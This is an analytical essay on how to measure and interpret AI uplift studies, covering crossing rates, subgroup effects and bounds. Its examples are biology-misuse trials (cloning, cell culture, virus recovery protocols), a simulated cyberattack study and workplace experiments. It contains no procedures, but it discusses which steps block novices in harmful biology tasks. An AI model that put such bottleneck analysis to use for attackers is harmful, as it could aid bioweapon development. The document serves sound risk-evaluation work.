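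The earnings results from before the time limit more closely resemble those of an uplift trial. The average effect was a statistically insignificant $82 a quarter. Almost every percentile below the median showed no effect, because women had no earnings in about half the quarters under either set of rules. Earnings rose between the 49th and 82nd percentiles and fell between the 88th and 97th, though the evidence for the fall is weaker.

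A pass-or-fail endpoint doesn't measure progress among people who fail. If more than 90% of people fail in both arms, the quantile effect is zero at every rank from the bottom to above the 90th percentile, even if AI helped some of them get further. Quantile effects can show changes in the lower tail only if the outcome is graded finely enough, for example by the number of steps completed.

Bitler and colleagues warn that their estimates don't identify the effect on any given woman, for the reason shown in the ten-person example. They also found that average effects for separate groups, such as women who had dropped out of school, missed most of the variation. In later work on the same experiment, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes found that assuming a constant effect within each group reproduced the quantile effects poorly. Uplift researchers have much less data to work with. The Connecticut experiment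 had thousands of people and four years of earnings records, while the biggest laboratory trial had 153 people for eight weeks.

### Does early progress lead to success?

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, which would make the AI arm's lead meaningful even without more final successes. Whether the lead is meaningful depends on what happens at the last step.

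Suppose that 20 of 100 novices reach the last step without AI and half of them finish, so 10 can do the task. With AI, 30 reach the last step. If half of those finish, 15 can do the task, and the 50% increase in novices reaching the last step exactly predicts the increase in those who finish. But the ten additional novices needed help to get that far, so they may be less able than the original 20. If only one in five of them finishes, the total is 12. If instead the AI system gives bad advice at the last step and only a third of all 30 finish, the total is 10, the same as without AI.

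Cell culture looks like the favourable case for measuring partial progress. With AI, nine more people reached the milestone and eleven more finished than without it. Each later transfer involved much the same work as the first, so a person who could do one had most of the skill needed to do three.

In cloning, 18 people in the control arm reached the milestone and 14 of them finished (78%), while 22 people in the AI arm reached it and 12 finished (55%). This comparison is not randomized, because AI may have affected who reached the milestone. The lower rate in the AI arm might mean that AI helped weaker people get that far or that it misled people near the end, but with so few people it might also be due to chance.

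Someone who picks the wrong piece of DNA early in cloning can also assemble it, grow it and send it off before sequencing results reveal the mistake. Participants in the AI arm requested their first materials sooner than those in the control arm, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people recorded as requesting the right materials then used the wrong ones, so the step counts also overstate progress here.

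Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm lost confidence that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm grew more confident that the models would have helped. The AI arm's loss of confidence is consistent with the models becoming less helpful over time. Both arms reported similar frustration and effort, so harder tasks probably don't explain the change.

An early lead followed by a bottleneck is still worth knowing about, because the model's limitations may be causing the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues put the 2025 questions to 2026 models and found that they gave correct advice on choosing DNA, so people who were stuck at that point could move on with a newer model. In that case, the number of people who got close helps estimate how many might cross next. It is much less informative if the obstacle is manual skill that no text can teach, or if the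 people who moved forward are still many steps away, as in Case C.

### A ten-person pilot

A much smaller study shows how a team's findings depend on which step it measures. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each tried to insert a gene into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to make a protein, and prepare a sample for a machine that could detect the protein. People who failed could try once more.

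| | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, passed day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First attempt, passed day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| First attempt, passed day 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Machine detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Day 1 was of little use as a milestone because nine of the ten participants passed it. Day 2 was the bottleneck, and everyone who passed it also passed day 3, so a team that recorded only day 2 would have learned nearly everything about who finished. But in each arm, one person completed all three days and the machine still detected no protein.

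After the first attempt, three people in the AI arm had finished, compared with one in the arm without AI. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would arise about one time in four. After the second attempt, the lead had shrunk to one person. This would happen if AI mainly saved people a failed attempt, but experts also helped anyone in either arm who was stuck, so the later figures partly reflect that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured the size of any uplift.

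They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because if most of the control arm succeeds, there is little room for AI to help. Such tasks produce few successes, which makes a trial hard to interpret, so they also recommend splitting the work into independent segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. Observers would record the number and type of mistakes in each segment, as well as whether the person passed. *Press the Red Button, Dave (2026)*, a commentary on the pilot, also calls for larger laboratory studies that measure more than whether people succeed.

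Testing a task in separate segments removes much of the guesswork about late bottlenecks. In an ordinary chain, only people who pass the early steps attempt the last one, and AI may have changed who they are. If everyone attempts the last segment, the comparison there is still between the full randomly assigned groups. Active Site did this in part by supplying the plasmids for virus production, so people who had failed at cloning could still attempt it, though they first had to succeed at cell culture. A team can still count who passed every segment, but that count will somewhat overestimate how many people would succeed alone, because they would have to carry weak results from one stage into the next.

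## Finding out who gains

If AI doubles the share of novices who can do a harmful task from 5% to 10%, the additional people might come from every background, or they might all be biology students who needed one good explanation. A developer deciding which users to screen would want to know which of these is true. Statisticians use the term heterogeneous treatment effect for an effect that differs in size or direction between kinds of people. Measuring one takes far more participants than measuring an average effect.

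### Subgroups and interactions

The simplest method is a subgroup analysis. The team divides participants by some trait, such as whether they have studied biology, and calculates the effect of AI within each group. Because AI access is assigned at random, the comparison within each group is fair. But biology training is not assigned at random, so if biologists gain more, the reason could be their training or something that goes with it, such as patience with tedious work.

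The difference between the effects in two subgroups is called an interaction. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, designed an experiment around a single interaction. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss, which meant reading a short report, diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The model for the results was

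score = β₀ + β₁ × (more educated) + β₂ × (AI) + β₃ × (more educated × AI)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the participant and 0 otherwise. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (β₁). AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations (β₂) and the more educated group's by 0.834. The interaction (β₃) is the second gain minus the first, about −0.41, so AI cut the gap between the groups from 0.548 to 0.139.

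Effects that large are unusual, and smaller interactions take many people to detect. Suppose each arm has *n* people whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two arms' means has a variance of 2/*n*. If the team splits each arm into two equal subgroups, each of the four groups has *n*/2 people and its mean has a variance of 2/*n*. The interaction is the difference between the two subgroups' effects, so its variance is the sum of all four, 8/*n*, which is four times as large. Detecting an interaction as big as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people.

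Interactions are usually smaller than that. In Case A, where everyone gained 0.3, a team needed 137 people per arm to detect the change in the mean. In the table, the average gain is still 0.3, but one half of the sample gains more than the other.

| Gain in one half | Gain in the other half | People per arm to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 137 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 550 |
| 0.375 | 0.225 | 2,200 |

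These figures use the same one-sided test as before. A team that doesn't know which group will gain more needs a two-sided test, which takes about a quarter more participants. Small subgroups require larger samples still. If only one participant in ten belongs to the group of interest, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes eleven times as many people as detecting the average effect.

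A team needs fewer participants if it recruits from the ends of the range. If the effect changes steadily with a normally distributed trait, comparing the top quarter of people with the bottom quarter takes only about 40% as many participants as comparing the top half with the bottom half. But the team has to turn away half the people it screens, and it gets no direct evidence about the middle.

Who gains more also depends on the scale of measurement. In this invented example, AI doubles the odds of success in both halves of a sample.

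| | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 50% | 67% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 17 |
| Weaker half | 10% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 8 |

The two halves gain equally when the gain is measured in odds, and the weaker half gains more when it is measured as a risk ratio. But the stronger half has twice as many newly able people. A team that wants to know where newly able people come from should therefore report the gain in percentage points, even if it tests for an interaction in odds.

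### Subgroups in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI varied with four characteristics, but only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

| Characteristic | P value for the interaction |
|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.90 |
| Previous experience of biology | 0.27 |
| Previous experience of AI | 0.12 |
| Searches on YouTube | 0.38 |

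None of the interaction tests came close to significance. Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test went with 1.95 times the odds of success in the control arm (P = 0.020) and 1.84 times the odds in the AI arm (P = 0.075). These odds ratios are almost the same, and the interaction test gives no sign of a difference. Comparing only the P values is a common mistake, and here it might lead someone to conclude that reasoning ability mattered only without AI.

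The tests could have reliably detected only large differences in how much AI helped different groups. Suppose the team had split participants into two equal halves by some trait. By a rough calculation from the published counts, AI would have had to raise success from 55% to 85% in one half and lower it from 55% to 46% in the other for the trial to have about a 75% chance of detecting the difference. Using the full range of a trait instead of splitting it helps a little, but the range for biology experience was narrow because the team had recruited people with little of it. On a 30-point scale, 84% scored 10 or less. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether AI helps people with a year of laboratory training more than people with none.

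YouTube searches are a doubtful characteristic to test, because participants made them after they knew which arm they were in, and people with AI searched the internet less. AI may have changed who counted as a heavy YouTube user, so the heavy users in the two arms may be different kinds of people.

It is also unclear whether participants who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. Within the AI arm, each standard deviation of additional use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Uploading more images had no clear association with success (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues conclude that their data are evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use leads to more success.

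That conclusion is reasonable for images, where the estimate is close to 1. For total use, the interval includes a large benefit, and the amount of use was not randomized. People whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which would make heavy users look worse, but diligent people may also have asked more questions, which would make heavy users look better. To learn whether heavier use helps, a team could give a random half of the AI arm extra training and weekly prompts to use the models, then compare the two halves.

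### What a net difference can hide

People can differ in what they gain from AI even if no trait the team measured predicts it. In the cell culture results, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a net gain of 13.5 percentage points. AI may have helped 13.5% of people succeed and caused nobody to fail, or it may have helped many more succeed while causing many others to fail who would have succeeded without it.

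If researchers could observe every person both with and without AI, they would know the percentage, *a*, who succeed either way. Given *a*, the success rates with and without AI determine the rest of the table.

| | Succeeds with AI | Fails with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without AI** | *a* | 55.3 − *a* (harmed) | 55.3 |
| **Fails without AI** | 68.8 − *a* (helped) | *a* − 24.1 | 44.7 |
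| **Total** | 68.8 | 31.2 | 100 |

No cell can be negative. The top right cell therefore requires *a* to be at most 55.3, and the bottom right cell requires it to be at least 24.1. Putting these two values into the other cells gives the bounds:

- The share whom AI helped is between 13.5% (68.8 − 55.3) and 44.7% (68.8 − 24.1).
- The share whom AI harmed is between 0% (55.3 − 55.3) and 31.2% (55.3 − 24.1).

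The two shares move together, so their difference is always 13.5 points. If AI helped 44.7% of people, it must have harmed 31.2%.

These bounds come from seeing each person in only one arm, so adding participants would not narrow them. A larger trial would only measure the two success rates more precisely. With 153 people, those rates are also uncertain, and the true net gain could be zero.

Some values inside the bounds are more plausible than others. If people who succeed without AI were no more or less likely than others to succeed with it, *a* would be 38.0 (55.3% of 68.8%), and AI would have helped 31% and harmed 17%. But better reasoners did better in both arms, so people who succeed without AI are probably more likely than others to succeed with it. That would put the share helped below 31%.

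A trait that predicts success also narrows the bounds on how many people AI helps or harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretest divides novices into two equal halves. AI raises success from 75% to 85% in the stronger half and from 35% to 53% in the weaker half, so the overall rate rises from 55% to 69%. From the overall rates alone, we can conclude only that AI helped at most 45% of people and harmed at most 31%. Calculating the bounds for each half and averaging them lowers these limits to 39% and 25%.

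The bounds matter for misuse because an attacker with time for several attempts could try both with and without AI. The AI arm's crossing rate may therefore understate how many people could eventually do the task. The share of people who could succeed with AI, without it or both is the sum of the two success rates minus *a*. For cell culture, that share is between 68.8% and 100%.

The bounds are narrow for a very hard task. In the three core tasks together, 5.2% of the AI arm succeeded, so AI cannot have helped more than 5.2% of people succeed, whatever it did to the rest. At most 11.8% could succeed with AI, without it, or both. These limits have the same sampling error as the rates, but they rule out the possibility that AI greatly helped one large group of novices and ruined the chances of another.

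### Wrong advice as a cause of failure

AI probably misled some people. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The most detailed evidence is Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the cloning task, which found far fewer workable plans than the original coding implied. They looked at two early decisions: which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Neither needs manual skill, so a chatbot should be useful. The table follows the 77 people in the AI arm to their last attempt.

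| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to AI | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

A faulty plan stopped 31 people, and the hands-on work stopped 17 of those whose plan could have worked.

Wrong advice does not always lower a person's chance of success. If the chatbot recommended the wrong DNA to someone who would have chosen the wrong DNA anyway, it failed to help but made nothing worse. Transcripts can show that a person followed bad advice, but not what that person would have done without it. In cloning, 15.6% of people succeeded with AI and 18.4% without it, so by the bounds AI could have caused anywhere from 3% to 18% of people to fail and anywhere from none to 16% to succeed. Coding the control arm's notebooks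 in the same way would show whether people with AI chose the wrong DNA more often than people without it.

Novices may also get poor answers because they don't know what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through ten medical scenarios with or without a language model. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as whether to go to hospital. According to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, people with a model made no better decisions than people who used online searches or their own judgement. Those using a model often didn't know what information it needed, and its replies mixed good recommendations with poor ones.

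A similar loss appears on a virology test. Hindustan Times reports that novices using language models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Some of that gap may exist because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used, but much of the models' knowledge probably never reached the novices' answers.

Reading transcripts is slow, and Righetti's METR post listed finding the models' mistakes in hundreds of pages of transcripts as an unsolved problem. But reading them is still one of the few ways to tell whether a novice failed because the model couldn't give the answer or because the novice didn't know how to ask for it. Better models directly fix only the first problem, although Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models also handled badly written questions better.

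### Where weaker workers gain most

Experiments in ordinary work have had far more participants than any laboratory trial, and most have found larger gains among weaker or less experienced people. The best known are by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, on customer support; Noy and Zhang, on professional writing; Dell'Acqua and colleagues, on management consulting; and Cui and colleagues, on programming. Cruces and colleagues summarise their results:

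| Experiment | Participants | Average effect of AI | Effect by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30% to 34% for novice or lower-skilled agents, little for the most experienced |
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals with degrees | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Larger gains for weaker writers |
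| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | About 43% for weaker consultants, 17% for the top half |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | Larger gains for less experienced developers |

Percentages exaggerate this pattern. Suppose AI lets every agent resolve 0.6 more issues per hour. That is a 30% gain for an agent who used to resolve two and a 15% gain for one who used to resolve four. The theoretical model in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) includes this effect. In the model, AI gives everyone the same first draft and skilled workers then add more to it, so differences between workers shrink as a proportion of their output but stay the same in absolute terms. This resembles Case A, where everyone moves up together.

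Equal gains can't explain all of these findings. The most experienced support agents gained almost nothing, which suggests that the AI system mostly told them things they already knew. Cruces and colleagues found that AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, even measured in standard deviations. The more educated group hadn't simply run out of room to improve, since scores with AI remained spread out.

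A field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba found losses among top performers. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents who answer customers' messages about refunds, returns and deliveries. The company randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. On average, the assistant made chats faster and raised customers' ratings.

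Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their ratings before the experiment. Agents with low ratings improved the most. The top fifth's ratings fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents used the assistant less than others, so excessive trust in it probably doesn't explain the decline. When they did use it, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted routines that already worked.

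For misuse, it matters which group produces the most newly able people, and that may not be the group whose average rises the most. The Argentine results illustrate this. Suppose scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with the pass mark measured from the less educated group's average without AI.

| Pass mark | Less educated, without and with AI | More educated, without and with AI |
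|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% and 22.4% | 7.3% and 26.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% and 3.9% | 0.7% and 5.3% |

The less educated group's average rose 1.5 times as much as the more educated group's. But at a pass mark of 2, about 20 more people per 100 pass in each group. At a pass mark of 3, the increase is larger in the more educated group, 4.6 per 100 compared with 3.8, because its members started closer to the mark. These figures assume normally distributed scores, and nobody has set a pass mark for answering an email, but the same arithmetic would apply to novices with and without some knowledge of biology.

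### Where weaker performers gain least

Otis and colleagues gave an AI business adviser to entrepreneurs in Kenya and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. As Cruces and colleagues describe the results, entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost.

Cruces and colleagues also cite two other studies in which AI helped more experienced or skilled people more. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), using data on more than 160,000 software developers, found gains concentrated among experienced developers and little evidence of gains for those early in their careers. Roldan (2024) found that AI helped stronger participants in a university debating competition more than weaker ones.

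An older study suggests that weaker users may do better without AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. It covered more than 36,000 people over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce any work on the site in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced users produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline on routine tasks.

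Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners struggle to notice faulty code and spend a long time repairing it. Their evidence covers a few days and a model from early 2023, and Italian programmers could still use rival chatbots or get round the ban on ChatGPT. This makes it weak evidence about current models, though their explanation fits the results of the cloning task two years later.

The kind of work may explain much of the disagreement. In customer support and business writing, the AI system can produce most of the finished product, so a weak worker who passes it on does well. But an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business and then carry it out, and a programmer has to find out whether the code works. Chen and Meng make a similar distinction. In their model, AI evens out performance on tasks it does well. For tasks beyond its competence, they cite evidence that skilled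 people use it to extend their own judgement, while weaker people do worse by relying on it.

### Novice and expert hackers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) compared how novices and experts performed in simulated cyberattacks with and without help from Meta's Llama 3 405B. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in offensive security and half in technical jobs but without security expertise. Each person had an hour to attack a practice system using only ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour to attack a different system of similar difficulty with the model's help. An attack had four phases, from exploring the network to gaining full control of a machine.

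| | Phases completed with AI, compared with without | Change in time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | About 9 minutes less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | Under 2 minutes less |

Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished all four phases with or without AI. The average number of phases completed rose, but the crossing rate stayed at zero. Wan and colleagues add that novices sped up on phases that would not have taken them much longer without AI. With no successes among about 31 novices, the experiment could rule out only completion rates above roughly 9%.

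Everyone used AI in the second hour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from that of an hour's practice. Comparing novices with experts removes the practice effect only if both groups learned equally from the first hour, and novices probably learned more. Some participants were also short of time in the second hour, which would have made AI look worse. Randomly choosing which hour each person had AI would have been an easy way to deal with the practice effect.

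The experiment's results are now mostly of historical interest because it tested Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model. The experiment's design is still useful because it gave novices and experts the same tasks and counted both the phases they completed and the people who finished.

### From office work to harmful tasks

In the workplace experiments, even the weakest participants had passed a selection process. The lowest performers on a support team, for example, had been hired and trained and could do the job. Cruces and colleagues point out that hiring narrows differences in education within firms. A complete novice, by contrast, may be so far below the threshold for a harmful task that even a gain larger than an expert's leaves the novice unable to do it.

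The experiments also made AI easy to use. In Argentina, the assistant already had the report that participants needed to analyse, so even a vague question could produce a good answer. Heavy users did well even when they put in little effort. A novice in a laboratory, by contrast, has to notice what is going wrong, decide which details matter, describe them to the chatbot and do the pipetting without its help.

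Biologists often say that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of pipetting. Students may try more than 50 times before they get it right, because the result depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the humidity. If manual skill is the main obstacle, better instructions will help only a little. In the Active Site trial, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they learned much of the work by watching it done.

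Other results from the same trial count against this view. Cell culture depends heavily on manual skill, yet more than half the control arm managed it, and the AI arm did even better. The models helped least with cloning, where the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues counted happened before the hands-on work began. Manual skill is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't predict which tasks AI helped with.

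Workplace studies may also measure things that don't matter for a harmful task. At Alibaba, AI made customers happier without reducing the share who came back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues interpret this as AI improving the conversation but not the outcome. An uplift study that relied on participants' confidence, or on how professional their plans looked, could likewise find an improvement even if AI hadn't made the plans more likely to work.

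Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's evidence suggests that the AI assistant they studied spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. Such a system can learn from a company's record of thousands of successful support calls. Some harmful tasks have few records of success, and developers try to remove dangerous material from what their models learn. Both would limit what AI could pass on to novices, though much less for tasks with ordinary scientific uses, such as cell culture.

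The pattern can also change with each model. If weaker users lose out mainly because AI gives them wrong answers, a model that stops making those mistakes could help beginners on tasks where earlier models set them back. Rodriguez and colleagues' tests of 2026 models suggest that advice on cloning has already improved in this way. The nonprofit Active Site expects data from a new 2026 study of novices, including chat logs, weekly notebook entries and results for each task, according to *Active Site*, its mentor page for the MATS research fellowship. If every participant took a short skills test before random assignment, a study like that could test whether weaker novices gain less than stronger ones from cloning advice.

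## Reading a study that reports only an average

Most uplift studies publish too little for a reader to work out who gained. Many give one mean for each arm, and as Cases A to C showed, two means don't reveal how many more people became able to do the task. They can still rule some answers out. A reader should look for four things, in this order:

1. What the researchers averaged: people, teams, questions or attempts.
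2. How widely the scores were spread, usually given as a standard deviation.
3. The score at which someone counts as able to do the task.
4. How many people reached that score.

If the fourth is missing, the first three put limits on it.

### How a mean limits the crossing rate

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, the mean is *m* and the threshold is *t*. The crossing rate is highest when everyone who crosses scores exactly *t* and everyone else scores 0. The mean is then *t* times the share who cross, so that share is *m* ÷ *t*. The crossing rate is lowest when everyone who crosses scores a perfect 1 and everyone else falls just short of *t*. If a share *c* crosses, the mean is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*t*, which makes *c* equal to (*m* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*). Together:

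(*m* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*) ≤ crossing rate ≤ *m* ÷ *t*

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 100%.

With a threshold of 0.5, a mean of 0.277 is consistent with any crossing rate from 0 to 55%. But if the mean is 0.778, at least 56% of people must have crossed, and if it is 0.167, at most 33% could have. So if the AI arm averaged 0.778 and the control arm 0.167, the crossing rate was at least 22 percentage points higher with AI, however the scores were spread.

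At any threshold between about 0.24 and 0.71, these two means imply a higher crossing rate in the AI arm, though the guaranteed gap is almost zero at either end of that range. At a threshold of 0.8, a mean of 0.778 is compatible with nobody crossing, so a reader has to choose the threshold before working out the limits.

The standard deviation can narrow the limits. If the threshold *t* is above the mean *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, the crossing rate cannot exceed *s*² ÷ (*s*² + (*t* − *m*)²), a result known as Cantelli's inequality. For a mean of 0.277 and a threshold of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the upper limit from 55% to 45%, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it to 17%. Assuming a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a crossing rate of about 1.3%, but that figure depends on the assumed curve.

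Charts often show the standard error instead, which measures how precisely the researchers know the mean. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of people gives the standard deviation. With nine people, a standard error of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.15, so a reader who mistook the standard error for the standard deviation would think the scores were only a third as spread out as they were.

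### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by SecureBio and Scale AI, is a good one to practise on. Its main result is that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The study also gives a figure of 4.16 for this comparison, but that is an odds ratio.

On most of the tests, the 5% and 17% are closer to shares of answers than shares of people. Ten of the 57 novices, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Each of them alternated between working with and without AI, so the same ten people supplied both sets of scores. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the long design and coding tasks. The team randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, and most did only one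 task.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, the team gave each of 60 questions to two people. The mean score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. An answer apparently counted only if it was completely right, since the team measured partial correctness separately. In that case, 27.7% is the share of answers that crossed the threshold, not the share of people who did. In a group of ten, the same average could mean that each person got about a quarter of their questions right, or that three people got nearly everything right and seven got nothing right.

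If all ten people answered the same number of questions with AI, the mean over answers equals the mean over people, and the limits apply. At most five of the ten could have got half or more of their questions right with AI, and at most one without it. But participants took their next task from whichever test had the fewest completed, so some may have answered many more virology questions than others. In an extreme case, nine people each answer one question with AI and get it right, while the tenth answers 23 and gets them all wrong. The mean over the 32 answers is then 0.28, even though nine of the ten people have perfect scores.

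The next table gives the limits for five of the study's comparisons at a threshold of 0.5, treating each mean as if it were an average over people.

| Task | Mean without AI | Mean with AI | Share crossing without AI | Share crossing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0 to 10% | 0 to 55% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0 to 21% | 0 to 83% |
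| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 16% to 100% | 7% to 100% |
| Coding task "Fragment" | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0 to 33% | 56% to 100% |
| Coding task "Evasion" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Fragment task is the only one where the means imply that more people crossed the threshold with AI. On the virology test, the crossing rate could have risen by 55 percentage points or fallen by 10. A large fall is implausible when the mean rose fivefold, but the means alone don't rule it out. The Evasion task is the easiest to interpret, because when scores can't go below 0, a mean of 0 is possible only if everyone scored 0.

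The Fragment means are averages over people, since about 15 people did each coding task and most did only one. Seven successes out of nine and one out of six would give means of 0.778 and 0.167. If that is what happened, the crossing rates were 78% and 17%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 3.5% of the time. The team describes this as the largest difference it observed, and across ten unrelated tasks, chance would produce at least one gap this unlikely about 30% of the time. AI users did better on seven of the eight task sets, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but the gap between 78% and 17% probably overstates the gain on this task.

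Averaging across tasks also hides where AI didn't help. In Scale AI's summary, the gaps were largest on longer, more complex tasks. Yet AI showed no advantage on the longest task, long-form virology, which took up to 13 hours, and nobody scored on Evasion. The team suggests that AI didn't help with long-form virology because everyone received the key published paper, so the task required reading rather than searching for information.

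*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares this study with the Active Site trial. It contrasts a fourfold gain on screen with a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, and concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The two numbers exaggerate the contrast, though the conclusion may be true. The first is a ratio of odds, mostly for answers to questions, while the second is a ratio of success rates for people doing practical tasks. Converted to a ratio of rates, the first falls to 3.4. Some of the remaining gap may exist because answering one question correctly is a much smaller achievement than completing a laboratory task.

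### Beating the average expert

The study also compares novices who had AI with experts who had only the internet. The novices had a higher mean on three of the four tests with expert scores. The table's last column shows what share of novices could have reached the expert mean, assuming that each novice answered the same number of questions.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts | Novices who reached the expert mean |
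|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.222 | 7% to 100% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.310 | 15% to 100% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0 to 78% |

Novices with AI could beat the experts on average even if only one in fourteen did as well as the average expert. They could also do worse than the experts on average, as they did in molecular biology, even if most of them beat the average expert. The averages therefore don't show whether most novices reached expert level.

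The time limits also favoured the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The comparison is a fair test of what a patient novice can achieve, but it doesn't show that AI gave novices the experts' knowledge.

Matching experts also proves little on a test that experts fail, and here they got more than three quarters of the virology questions wrong. A team that uses experts to set a threshold should choose a score that separates people who can do the laboratory work from people who can't, then report how many experts and how many novices reach it.

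The models' own high scores also make averages harder to interpret. In the 2025 data, the best model working alone scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the mean of novices with AI. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview gives the model's score on a multimodal virology test as 0.574, against an expert average of 0.221. A novice could now beat the average expert on that test by copying the model's answers without understanding them. Means in later studies of this kind will probably rise partly because people have learned to copy, and such a rise would be weak evidence about what they could do in a laboratory.

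### Higher scores without a workable plan

The mean can also rise a long way while nobody crosses the threshold, as in Anthropic's recent trials of Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise, so the trials are relevant to the argument that trained people will become dangerous before novices do.

In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol against 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The competence threshold is therefore zero critical failures.

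| Group | People | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The table leaves out the six people who had only the internet. They did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three, which may explain some of the differences between models.

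Participants using Mythos Preview averaged about a third fewer failures than those using Opus 4.6, but nobody in either group produced a complete protocol, so the crossing rate stayed at zero. The best protocol written with each model had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. With only 12 people in the Mythos Preview group, zero successes is still compatible with a true crossing rate as high as about 22%.

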